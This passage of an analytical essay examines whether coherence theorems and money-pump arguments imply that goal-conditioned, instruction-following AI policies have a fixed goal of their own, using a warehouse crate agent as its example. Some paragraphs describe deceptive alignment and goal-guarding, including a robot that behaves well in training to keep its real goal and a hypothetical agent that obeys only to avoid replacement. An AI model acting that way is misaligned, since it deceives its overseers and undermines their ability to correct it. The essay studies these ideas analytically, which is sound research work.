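# Coherence and money-pump arguments applied to goal-conditioned policies

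## Goal-conditioned policies, utility functions and money pumps

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions that takes a goal as one of its inputs. The same rule produces different behaviour when it is given a different goal. AI systems that follow instructions work roughly this way, since a user can ask the same system to book a flight and later to cancel it.

Coherence arguments in decision theory concern agents whose preferences do not fit together. According to these arguments, an agent that does not maximise the expected value of some utility function can lose things it values and gain nothing in return. Philosophers and economists developed the arguments for agents with a single set of preferences. A goal-conditioned policy seems to have one set for every goal it might be given, and it is not obvious what the arguments imply for such a policy.

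### Policies that take a goal as input

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, formally defines a goal-conditioned policy π as a function that assigns a probability distribution over the next action, π(h, g), to each pair of a history h and a goal g. A history is the record of the environment's states and the agent's actions up to the present. An ordinary policy assigns such a distribution to each history alone. Fixing g therefore turns a goal-conditioned policy into an ordinary one, so one can think of a goal-conditioned policy as a family of ordinary policies indexed by goal.

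The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) describes a single function V(s, g) trained to estimate the long-term reward from any state s under any goal g, including goals not used in training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes this set-up as one in which every goal has its own reward function and the goal stays fixed for an episode, or one run of the task.

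The main example of a goal-conditioned policy today is a language model that follows instructions. In *General agents contain world models*, whose framework Cifuentes extends, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) include instruction following among the goals they consider, along with reaching a given state of the world or passing through several states in a set order. They assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that it achieves its goals nearly as often as the best possible policy would, and they impose no axioms of rationality. (Results that infer an agent's structure from its competence are called selection theorems.) So calling something a goal-conditioned policy leaves open whether it is coherent in any sense.

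*EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to choose actions from a goal and a history, gives the example of an agent at the checkout page of an online shop. If the goal is to buy now, the agent should place the order; if the goal is to revise the selection, it should go back to the cart. The page, the history and the available actions are the same in both cases, and only the goal differs. In commercial systems, several parties may contribute to the goal. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which the model gives priority to instructions from the platform, then the developer, then the user. Most of what follows can treat the result as one instruction. The term "instructed goal" will refer to whatever goal the policy receives from outside for one task or episode.

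The running example is a warehouse agent with a gripper that can hold one crate. On some days its operator tells it to hold the red crate, and on other days the blue one. The agent follows these instructions, so on a red day it will swap the blue crate for the red one, and on a blue day it will swap back.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

To say that an agent prefers A to B is to say that it ranks A as the more desirable or choice-worthy of the two. An agent that ranks them exactly equal is indifferent. A lottery, in the technical sense, is any option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities, such as a 30% chance of the red crate and a 70% chance of an empty gripper. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

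EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The numbers come from the agent's attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holiday destinations, but it also works with crates. Suppose that on a red day the agent likes the red crate best, an empty gripper less, and the blue crate least because it gets in the way. We can give the blue crate a utility of 0 and the red crate a utility of 1, then find the gamble between the two crates that the agent considers exactly as good as an empty gripper. If that gamble gives the red crate with probability 1/4, the empty gripper has utility 1/4. The endpoints are arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the empty gripper would have utility 2, and the numbers would describe the same preferences equally well.

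This procedure takes for granted that the agent evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences allow that assumption. Their theorem, VNM for short, rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
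- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

A finite set of outcomes can be combined into lotteries, including lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes. An agent's preferences over all these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. A theorem like this, which shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximising something, is called a representation theorem. Here, an agent is "coherent" if its preferences satisfy the axioms. The theorem guarantees only that an observer could describe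 a coherent agent's preferences as maximising expected utility, so the agent need not store a table of utilities or do any calculations.

Whoever applies the theorem has to supply the set of outcomes, and the axioms do not settle whether "holding the red crate" and "holding the red crate after a request for the red crate" are one outcome or two. The theorem also contains nothing about losses. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, makes this point against AI safety writers who have long cited VNM as proof that incoherent agents will throw away things they value. An agent that violates an axiom lacks a utility function of the required kind, but the theorem does not show that the agent will lose anything as a result.

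### The money pump

The losses come from a different argument. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. It starts with A and 10 coins, and each preference is strong enough that it will pay a coin to trade for the option it prefers. A trader offers it C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging one coin each time. The agent accepts every trade because it prefers what it is offered to what it holds. It ends up with A again, but with only 7 coins. It could have kept A and all 10 coins by refusing every offer, and the trader can now repeat the cycle.

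The basic money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that it ranks the result below that of another plan it could have chosen. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a new professor who pays a university dean a $20 bribe for each switch among three job contracts. After three switches, the professor has the original offer again and is $60 poorer.

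As it stands, the pump works only on an agent that considers each trade in isolation. An agent that knows the whole series in advance can reason backwards from the end. It sees that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A and less money. It prefers to keep C, so it makes the first trade and refuses the second. It has then paid 1 for something it prefers to A, so it has not been exploited.

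Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The agent starts with A, and the trader first offers to end the trading if it pays one coin and keeps A. If it refuses, it can swap A for B at no charge, which also ends the trading. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C at no charge. It would accept this last offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would choose B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less one coin and B. The agent pays, since its preference for A over B outweighs a coin. This version is much harder to dismiss than the familiar one because the agent pays to keep what it already had while knowing every offer to come.

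Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout the series of offers. This is a natural assumption for an agent with one set of preferences. The warehouse agent's preferences stay constant within a single day, but they change as soon as the operator changes the instruction.

Predicting how AI will behave takes a further step beyond money-pump arguments. Gustafsson's conclusion is about rationality: an agent ought not to have preferences of this kind. Thornley points out that writers on AI safety usually want a factual conclusion instead, namely that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies and so will in fact be coherent. That conclusion requires some mechanism that makes agents coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out roughly what an agent would need in order to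 reform itself. It must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, face a realistic chance of a loss large enough to care about, take the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. An outside party with power over the agent, such as its developer, could also change them. "Coherence pressure" refers to any process that removes incoherence from an agent, whether training, competition or self-correction. How strong this pressure is remains an open question, and AI Impacts allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

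### Three kinds of utility function

AI Impacts, crediting the researcher Rohin Shah, notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function always rates exactly that history above all others. Asking whether an agent "has a utility function" therefore means little until we specify what the function may depend on. For the warehouse agent, a small table of utilities covers the possibilities.

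| Instruction that day | Holds red crate | Holds nothing | Holds blue crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the red crate | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Hold the blue crate | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Each row is a goal-relative utility function, U_g, which represents the agent's choices while goal g is the instruction. If the agent satisfies the axioms on red days, the theorem gives the upper row, and likewise for blue days and the lower row. Guo and colleagues make the same division in their account of a language-model agent. An action's probabilities of leading to various results are the same under every goal, while a goal-specific score, u_g, measures how useful each result is. The value of an action is its expected score. The warehouse agent therefore keeps its knowledge of the warehouse from day to day while its criterion for success changes.

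The whole table is an instruction-inclusive utility function, which assigns a number to each pair of an instruction and an outcome. The function stays the same from day to day, and only the instruction changes. But the table contains more information than its two rows taken separately, because it puts red days and blue days on a common scale. Deriving that scale from the axioms would require the agent to rank a successful red day against a successful blue day, and whether it must have such a ranking is disputed.

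An unconditional utility function depends only on outcomes, not on the instruction, so it would need the same row of scores every day. If an outcome is just what the gripper holds, no single row can represent this agent's choices, because the red crate would have to score both higher and lower than the blue one.

An obedient agent can still have an unconditional utility function. Suppose the outcomes are whole years, and a second warehouse agent wants to spend as many days as possible, over the long run, with the blue crate in its gripper. It expects its operators to replace it if it disobeys, so it picks up the red crate on red days. Its utility function doesn't depend on the instruction, which matters to it only as evidence of what the operators will do next. On an ordinary day, nobody could distinguish it from the first agent by watching what it picks up.

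This raises two questions. If an agent is coherent under each instruction but has no unconditional utility function, must it violate an axiom or lose something by its own standards? And does coherence pressure on a goal-conditioned policy make it better at pursuing each instructed goal, or does it make the agent's behavior under different instructions serve a single aim? Training might produce an unconditional utility function even if no axiom requires one.

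This matters to the debate about AI risk because some arguments that a trained AI will protect its own goals assume that it has a lasting goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well in training so that training won't change its real objective. The first of the paper's three conditions for deceptive alignment is that the objective extends across parameter updates, the changes training makes to the system. In the paper's example, a robot wants to reach corner B of a grid, but its trainers want it to go to corner A. Only the first two of its five episodes are training. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training rewrites its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in the other three. A robot whose only goal was to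 reach the corner named in the current episode would gain nothing by waiting. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) treats this passage as the canonical public statement of what it calls the classic goal-guarding story.

Only the second warehouse agent fits that story. The difference also matters in practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists misaligned goals among the specific risks from its models, and its remedy is for the assistant to follow the chain of command carefully. If coherence required every instruction-following policy to have an underlying unconditional utility function, the assistant's obedience would last only as long as it maximised that function. The goal-guarding story cannot settle whether such a function exists. As a passage quoted in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* notes, the fact that an agent with a fixed goal wants to keep it does not explain how the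 agent came to have one.

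## What the axioms of expected utility imply when preferences depend on the instruction

If the warehouse agent is coherent on red days and on blue days, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives it a goal-relative utility function for each kind of day, U_red and U_blue. The theorem applies to each kind of day separately, without using any fact about the other.

Each function leaves its unit and zero point open, so for any goal g, the functions that represent the agent's ranking under g are exactly those of the form

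V_g(o) = a_g · U_g(o) + b_g, with a_g > 0

where o is an outcome. The shift b_g makes no difference to the ranking because it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every lottery. The scale a_g stretches all the gaps between lotteries in the same proportion. A policy that is coherent under each of k goals therefore comes with 2k free constants, and nothing in the axioms links the constants for one goal to those for another.

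Suppose we multiply the blue-day scores by 100 and add 7. The red crate, the empty gripper and the blue crate now score 7, 32 and 107 on blue days, and still score 1, 1/4 and 0 on red days. The agent behaves exactly as before. None of its preferences imply that blue days matter a hundred times as much as red ones, or that fetching the wrong crate on a blue day (7) is better than fetching the right one on a red day (1), although comparing the two rows would suggest both.

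No choice of the free constants lets a function of the outcome alone fit every instruction, because multiplying by a positive constant never reverses the order of the two crates. If the function may also depend on the instruction, infinitely many functions fit, because U(g, o) = a_g · U_g(o) + b_g works for any a_g > 0 and any b_g. Coherence under each goal therefore does yield utility functions over instructions and outcomes, but far too many of them.

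### The instruction as a frame

Perhaps no unconditional utility function fits the agent's behaviour, but a looser unconditional preference, one that allows ties or leaves some options unranked, might. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, study this question for human choosers. They write a choice problem as a pair: a menu A of options and a "frame" f, meaning information that should not matter to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. In one class of cases, each frame triggers its own ranking, and the chooser picks the top-ranked option on the menu. The warehouse agent chooses in the same way, with instructions in place of frames.

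An observer who sees the menus and the choices but never hears the instructions cannot explain the agent's behaviour with one preference relation, even an incomplete one. When all three results are available, the agent sometimes takes the red crate and sometimes the blue one, but never leaves its gripper empty. When the only options are the red crate and an empty gripper, it takes the crate on red days and stays empty on blue days. When the options are the blue crate and an empty gripper, it takes the crate on blue days and stays empty on red days. Since the agent never stays empty when both crates are on offer, at least one crate must be preferred to the empty gripper. But neither can be, because the agent sometimes stays empty when offered either crate alone. Salant and Rubinstein prove the point with a structurally identical case, a person who maximises an ordering in a good mood and minimises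 it in a bad one.

They also find the condition under which a single transitive relation, possibly with gaps, explains the pooled choices. Whenever the chooser picks x from one menu under one frame and from another menu under another frame, some frame must lead it to pick x from the two menus combined. The warehouse agent fails this condition because no instruction leads it to refuse both crates. If we add a third instruction, "hold nothing", the condition holds. But every result is then the best one under some instruction, so the relation that explains the agent's choices ranks no result above any other and is useless as an unconditional preference. This is likely to be the usual situation for a flexible policy, because the more goals it can serve, the less likely it is that any ranking of results holds under all of them.

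The argument so far assumes that the instruction ought not to matter, but Salant and Rubinstein warn against making such an assumption automatically. A matchmaker who must pair a man with a particular woman will choose differently for different women. A rational matchmaker regards these pairings as different outcomes, so the woman is not a frame, meaning a circumstance that should be irrelevant to the choice. An instruction seems much closer to the woman than to the order of names on a ballot. Fetching the red crate for someone who asked for it is a different outcome from fetching it for someone who asked for the blue one, at least for an agent whose job is to do as its operator asks. A change of wording that leaves the request the same would be a real frame, and the charge of incoherence would have some force if the agent fetched the red crate when the operator said "please" and the blue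 one otherwise.

### What would fix the constants

If the instruction is part of the outcome, the utility function is again defined over pairs and again has free constants. Economists met the same problem in insurance, where the value of a prize can depend on the state in which a person receives it. For example, money may be worth more or less to someone who has lost their health. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, assign a utility to each pair of a prize and a state, and ask which preferences would determine those utilities. For the warehouse agent, the states are the instructions and the prizes are what it ends up holding.

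A first step is to let the agent rank plans before it knows the instruction. A plan (an "act", in their terms) lists one lottery for each state. One plan might be to hold the red crate if the instruction is red and nothing if it is blue. Another might be to hold nothing if it is red and the blue crate if it is blue. If the ranking of all such plans satisfies the axioms, there is a function w(x, s) of prize and state whose sum gives the value of each plan, and the remaining freedom is

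v(x, s) = c · w(x, s) + d(s), with c > 0

All states now share one scale, but each still has its own shift. With the original crate scores and equally likely instructions, the agent is indifferent between the two plans, since each gives one full success and one empty gripper. If the blue scores are multiplied by 100, it prefers the second plan by a wide margin, so a choice between plans is evidence about the relative scale. Adding 7 to the blue scores raises the value of every plan equally and therefore changes no choices.

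The scale isn't fully settled either, because the function w combines how much the agent cares about a state with how likely it thinks the state is. An agent that considers blue days twice as likely as red ones makes the same plans as an agent that considers them equally likely but cares twice as much about blue days. We could separate caring from likelihood if the operator chose the instruction by tossing a coin that the agent knew to be fair.

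To fix the shifts as well, the agent must rank lotteries that mix the instructions themselves. It would have to compare, say, a 30% chance of holding the blue crate under a blue instruction and a 70% chance of holding nothing under a red one with the reverse chances. Karni and Schmeidler call these prize-state lotteries. If the agent ranks all of them and the ranking satisfies the axioms, the utilities are unique except for one scale and one shift for the whole table. The 2k free constants have shrunk to two. (Their full theory requires the agent to have both rankings and adds an axiom that makes the two agree within each state, which lets them recover the agent's probabilities too. The later *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) shows that axioms of this kind are necessary as well as sufficient for such a representation.)

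An instruction-inclusive utility function adds this complete ranking to the separate functions U_g. The ranking includes a comparison of a successful red day with a successful blue day, and it is not obvious what this comparison means. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a football fan who must compare watching a game in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home while the sun shines. They admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing this choice, since nobody chooses the weather, but they argue that people often do influence the state. A traveller who cancels a flight in a storm and goes by land has changed the probabilities of living to various ages, and so has revealed a preference among lotteries over states. For an instructed agent, the corresponding act would be to influence which instruction it receives, and an agent with the complete ranking might have a reason to do so.

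According to a common view in this literature, choices can settle state-dependent utilities only when the chooser has such influence. Baccelli (2019) argues in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that a solution is possible without it. But this dispute is about how an observer could discover the ranking, not whether the agent must have one, and the axioms applied goal by goal don't require one.

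The free shifts also appear when language models are trained. Developers often train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses, on human judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Poolwise* (2026) includes a short proof that this method leaves a constant undetermined for every prompt. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change the difference in reward between two responses to that prompt. The usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, turns these differences into predicted probabilities of preference, so it is the same for the old and new rewards. Depending on c, the share of the variation in reward that lies between prompts can be anything from zero to just under one.

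The function c(x) has the same role as b_g. The scale is less free here than in the axioms, because multiplying one prompt's rewards would change the predicted probabilities. Training on numerical ratings also fixes the shift, since it pulls the average reward for each prompt towards the raters' average. Another remedy is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that this makes sense if one scalar reward underlies all human comparisons. That assumption is plausible for two prompts that differ by a word and mean the same thing, but less plausible if the reward function changes sharply from one prompt to the next. In each of these cases, the common scale comes from the raters or from an assumption about them, not from coherence within each prompt.

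### A utility function for any behaviour

Adding the instruction to the outcome made the warehouse agent coherent. One can go on adding. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that turns any policy at all into a maximiser of utility. Let h be the history so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

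The policy receives 1 at every step. A policy that acts differently at any point receives less, so the original policy maximises U. The same argument covers a goal-conditioned policy if we count the instruction as part of the history.

Under this construction, a goal-conditioned policy has one utility function that holds across instructions, but so does an agent that fetches the wrong crate every day, one that swaps crates until its battery dies, and a motionless gripper. The function is derived from the policy, so using it to predict what the policy will do in a new situation requires already knowing the answer. Shah anticipates the worry that this would leave the VNM theorem with no content. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and the construction assumes an observer who sees only definite histories. Without probabilities, little remains of the axioms except transitivity, which no single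 observed history can violate.

Shah wanted to show that intelligence alone does not imply dangerous goals. Many people had argued that a sufficiently capable agent will look coherent, that a coherent agent maximises expected utility, and that such maximisers are dangerous. If every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function, the last step needs a further premise about what that function is like.

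A utility function over instructions and outcomes still rules out a good deal of behavior, unlike Shah's U, which rules out none. If the warehouse agent has such a function, its preferences cannot form a cycle on a red day, and it cannot choose differently on two red days that offer it the same lotteries unless it is indifferent. An unconditional utility function rules out much more. We therefore learn more from a claim of coherence when the utility function can depend on fewer things.

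### The toy coherence theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) use this point to defend coherence arguments. They treat coherence as a question of whether an agent maximises utility over some specific kind of thing, and they choose a kind for which the question is not trivial.

In their setting, time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step the agent takes an action that may depend on the time and the current state, and the state and action together determine the next state with certainty. Only the state at T has value. If all final states are equally good, every policy is trivially optimal.

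The theorem is that some policies are optimal only for those trivial values. The simplest example is a policy of never moving, in a world where every state can be reached from every other. The agent stays in X when it could go to Y, so X must be at least as good as Y. It also stays in Y when it could go to X, so Y must be at least as good as X. The same holds for every pair of states, so all states must tie.

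The general proof works backwards from T. The value of a state S at time t is the best value that the agent can reach from it:

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1], over all states S′ that are reachable from S in one step

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from two different states, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, each must be worth at least as much as the other, so A and B have equal value. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must then have equal value too. These ties can form chains, and if the chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for trivial values, which are the same for every final state. If they don't, we can order the groups of tied states according to the agent's remaining choices to find non-trivial values for which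 the policy is optimal.

The warehouse agent passes the coherence test when its goal is fixed. Suppose the state is what the gripper holds, every swap is possible at every step, and the instruction is always red. The agent then goes to the red crate from wherever it starts, which is optimal if red scores 1 and the alternatives score 1/4 and 0.

Next, let the instruction vary from day to day, and treat each day as one run. The instruction must now be part of the state, because the theorem covers only policies that depend on state and time. If the final values depend only on what the gripper holds, and not on the instruction, then the agent's choices on red days imply that the red crate is at least as good as the blue one. Its choices on blue days imply the reverse, so the two crates tie. An empty gripper could still be worse than both. But suppose that on some blue days the blue crate is missing,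 and the agent stays empty rather than hold the red crate. Then empty is at least as good as red, while ordinary red days imply that red is at least as good as empty, so all three tie and only the trivial values remain.

If we assign final values to pairs of instruction and gripper contents, no tie arises. The agent cannot turn a red day into a blue one, so no state gives it a choice between success on a red day and success on a blue day. Its choices therefore don't constrain how the two compare. We can use the crate table as the final values, with any constants we like.

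A change of instruction in the middle of the day is harder to accommodate. Suppose the agent starts empty, has enough battery to pick up one crate, and knows that the instruction will change from red to blue at noon. An agent that serves whatever instruction is in force picks up the red crate at once and ends the day holding it under a blue instruction, though it could have waited and picked up the blue crate. On days when the instruction is blue from the start, it picks up the blue crate. Both "red crate, blue instruction" and "blue crate, blue instruction" were available in each case, and the agent brought about the first in one and the second in the other. The theorem therefore requires the two outcomes to have equal value, even though the value of an outcome can depend on the final instruction.

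We can remove this tie by counting the morning's instruction as part of the final state, or by rewarding the agent for every hour that it holds the crate requested at the time. But the setting rightly excludes rewards along the way, because if we can choose them freely, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial objective, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. The example shows that an agent can be coherent under each instruction at the moment of choice without being coherent about final states. This does not mean the agent has gone wrong, since its operator may really have wanted the red crate that morning.

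The theorem is a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. They expect the argument to survive when the policy is only nearly optimal, with small differences in value instead of exact ties. In the discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a commenter raises the more basic objection that the theorem assumes values over outcomes. Coherence theorems normally start from preferences and derive the utility function from them. Wentworth replies that any system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximised utility over things far away from it.

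That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a goal-conditioned policy has a goal of its own. Such a policy can plan months ahead for an instructed goal, with U_g as the values at the end of the plan. A game in an earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024), shows why the theorem cannot distinguish this policy from an agent with its own goal. A player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99 using a few permitted operations, and only the final number earns points. The player can store the value of holding each number at each turn. From 23, the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the stored value of 23 at turn 5 must equal the largest of the values stored for those four numbers at turn 6. Consistency conditions like this one come from the rules for changing the number, and they hold however many points each final number earns, because the points enter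 only at the last turn. A player given a new scoring table every morning could satisfy the conditions every day, with a new set of stored values each time.

### Becoming coherent by becoming conditional

So far the preferences have depended on the instruction from the start, but an incoherent agent might also come to have such preferences. In *One path to coherence*, the pseudonymous writer porby (2023) considers an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and asks how it should repair itself. The agent can't use its own preferences to decide which link to break, because if it could, there would have been no cycle. One option, which porby calls conditionalization, is to keep the behaviour and change what the preferences are about. The agent stops caring about A, B and C as states of the world and instead prefers to produce certain outputs given certain inputs. For example, it trades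 for A when it holds B, and for C when it holds A. It behaves as before, but now satisfies the VNM axioms.

An ideal predictor, a system that has perfectly learned the task of predicting text, is an example of an agent whose preferences depend on its input. It can continue a story in which someone gains money or one in which someone loses it. It has no preference between the two as states of the world, but it maximises a utility function over its outputs, given its inputs. porby argues that for a system already close to this ideal, the simplest route to coherence is making its preferences more conditional, since steering its behaviour towards fixed states of the world would conflict with many conditional preferences it already has. The same change would be destructive for humans, because our preferences about the world are connected, and making one conditional would affect others that we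 would not want to lose.

In the case of the cycle, this is very nearly Shah's construction again. Any behaviour becomes coherent if the agent may condition on enough. porby's argument adds a claim about the direction in which a system will change under pressure, and that claim could be false. For instructed policies, the argument suggests a move towards goal-relative utility functions, because a model trained to respond to its current input could remove its inconsistencies under each instruction without acquiring a single aim across them.

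But porby also sets a limit to the argument. An agent that makes its cycle conditional is coherent, but it still loses a coin at every turn. Agents that resolve their incoherence in ways that preserve resources will tend to survive better, or at least control more of their surroundings, and in time they will dominate the population. This selection need not act on the weights of a neural network. If people wrap a perfectly conditional predictor in larger programs, competition can favour some of those programs over others. porby had looked for ways a slightly imperfect predictor might drift into pursuing its own goals, and found it hard to construct one without such outside pressure.

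The limit matters less for some conditional agents than for others. The agent with the cycle loses coins because of its particular conditional preferences. An agent that conditions only on its instruction may waste nothing while the instruction stands, so an operator who wants crates moved without waste has good reason to keep using it. Competition penalises conditional preferences when they waste resources, so we would need to know when dependence on instructions wastes them.

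### Goals as models of a desired world

Everything above assumes that the agent, given a goal, can rank all lotteries over the outcomes, which may already be too strong an assumption. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes describing an intelligent agent's goals as models of how it wants the world to be, just as its beliefs form a model of how the world is. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing quite what a world-model is.

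Ngo writes that utility functions are "global but shallow whereas goal-models are local but deep". A typical utility function assigns a number to every possible world based on fairly simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. By contrast, someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of the ideal and how its parts fit together, but may be unable to say how far a given cathedral falls short of it, or what chance of one flawed cathedral would be worth a given chance of another. VNM requires these comparisons. Without them, we cannot use the method that gave the empty gripper a utility of 1/4, so there is no U_g and the question of its constants does not arise.

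Such an agent can still act effectively. A rocket locked on to a target checks and corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks this kind of steering describes agents best when they are already close to their goal. A student who hopes to run a large company has to choose among plans by their chance of success, which looks much more like ordinary expected utility. One reply to the post suggests that a goal-model will sometimes still yield a full or partial preference ordering for the limited range of situations in which the agent has to act.

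Another reply gives an example that closely fits the definition of a goal-conditioned policy. A decision transformer is a model trained to predict records of behaviour, such as games played by various players. To use it as an agent, one conditions it on a result, such as the player eventually winning, and takes the actions it predicts. It contains no utility or reward function, and one cannot necessarily even use it to estimate how likely the goal is. It often performs well, but it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to bring about the result it was conditioned on. It can therefore take a goal as input and pursue it with some success without being coherent relative to that goal.

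## Money pumps that work by changing the instruction

The axioms allow a goal-conditioned policy to have a separate, unrelated utility function for each instruction. Money-pump arguments might still show that such a policy wastes something it values, because an agent whose goal keeps changing can pay repeatedly to get back the same crate.

### A pump inside one instruction

An agent can also have cyclic preferences under a single instruction. Suppose the operator asks for the best red crate, and the warehouse has three red crates, P, Q and R. The agent compares crates in pairs on colour, condition and weight, and prefers the one that does better on at least two of these criteria. From best to worst, the crates rank P, Q, R on colour, Q, R, P on condition, and R, P, Q on weight. The agent therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions this kind of rule as one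 source of cyclic preferences.

If the agent holds P, a trader who uses Gustafsson's order of offers can make it pay a coin just to keep P. Gustafsson also describes a longer series of offers in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 at the start, provided that an extra penny doesn't change its preferences.

This is a loss because the instruction stayed the same and the operator would rather have the coin. The agent can remove the cycle by, for instance, ranking crates by their total score on the three features. This repairs U_red without changing U_blue. Gustafsson thinks the agent has reason to make the repair even if it never meets such a trader. On this view there is no "rational luck", meaning that whether preferences are rational cannot depend on the situation the agent happens to face. One possible pump is therefore enough to show that they are irrational.

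### Ten changes of instruction

Now suppose the agent's preferences are coherent under each instruction. It has 100 coins, each swap costs 1, and it is holding the red crate at the end of a red day. The instruction then changes every morning for ten days, starting with blue and ending with red. Each morning the agent has the wrong crate and pays to swap. On the tenth day it holds the red crate, as it did at the start, and has 90 coins left.

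*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines the victim of a money pump as someone who pays a fee and arrives back at an earlier decision position. The warehouse agent does this every two days if the instruction keeps changing forever, but the definition doesn't account for what happens in between.

| Policy | Red days with the right crate | Blue days with the right crate | Final crate | Coins left |
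|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap at every change | 5 | 5 | Red | 90 |
| Refuse every swap | 5 | 0 | Red | 100 |

The ten coins bought five successful blue days. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley counts an agent as exploited only if it loses something that it itself cares about, so we need to know by whose standard the purchase was bad.

If each instructed goal covers only its own day, the agent makes no losing trade by the standard of any of the ten goals. On the first day, the blue goal ranks the blue crate with 99 coins above the red crate with 100. On the second, the red goal ranks the red crate with 98 coins above the blue crate with 99. Each day, the agent takes the option that the day's goal ranks higher. By the tenth day, it can no longer have the red crate and 100 coins, because it has spent some coins on earlier goals.

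Swapping may be a loss when judged by the user's lasting interests. If the right crate is worth 5 coins a day to the user, swapping every day yields 50 coins' worth of success for 10 coins, a net gain of 40, while refusing yields only 25. But if the right crate is worth 1.5 coins a day, swapping yields 15 − 10 = 5 and refusing yields 7.5. Each swap still looks worthwhile on the day, since it buys 1.5 coins' worth of success for 1 coin. However, each blue day costs 2 coins, one to fetch the blue crate and one to bring back the red, and a goal that covers a single day leaves out the second coin. Whenever the right crate is worth between 1 and 2 coins a day, the agent does well by the standard of each instruction but wastes the user's money.

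That is the user's loss. It is the agent's loss too only if the agent has its own standard for ranking whole series of days and the swaps do badly by that standard. For example, the agent might want to end the ten days with as many coins as possible for whatever crate it then holds. By that standard, it has followed a dominated strategy. If it instead valued each successful day at 5 coins, the swaps would be worthwhile.

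One might object that on both red days and blue days, the agent would rather have the red crate and 100 coins than the red crate and 90. But this agreement between its goals counts against the ten swaps only if each goal ranks the final holdings and ignores the days leading up to them. If they do, their shared preference for more coins is already a standard that holds across instructions, though a very limited one, and the agent loses by that standard.

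### Users and adversaries

A user who supplies different customers on different days needs each of the ten instructions carried out, so an agent that stopped swapping would serve this user poorly. Now suppose someone else gains control of the instructions, collects the swap fees, and changes the instruction ten times in ten minutes, so that no crate leaves the warehouse. The agent makes the same ten swaps and pays the same ten coins, but the user gets nothing in return.

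The agent has the same preferences in both cases, so something else must make the second case exploitation. The obvious remedies also don't change the agent's preferences between crates. The operator could have the agent check who sent an instruction, or ask for confirmation when instructions change too quickly.

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that competition can protect consumers from money pumps, even though they may value consumption differently at different times and may wrongly predict their own behaviour. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, although a monopolist could have exploited them. The person who controls the warehouse agent's instructions resembles the monopolist. Competition might lower the swap fee, but it would not give the agent a second source of instructions. An earlier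 version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, such losing series are plausible only if people wrongly predict their own behaviour, so foresight might also protect the warehouse agent.

### Gustafsson's assumptions about sequential choice

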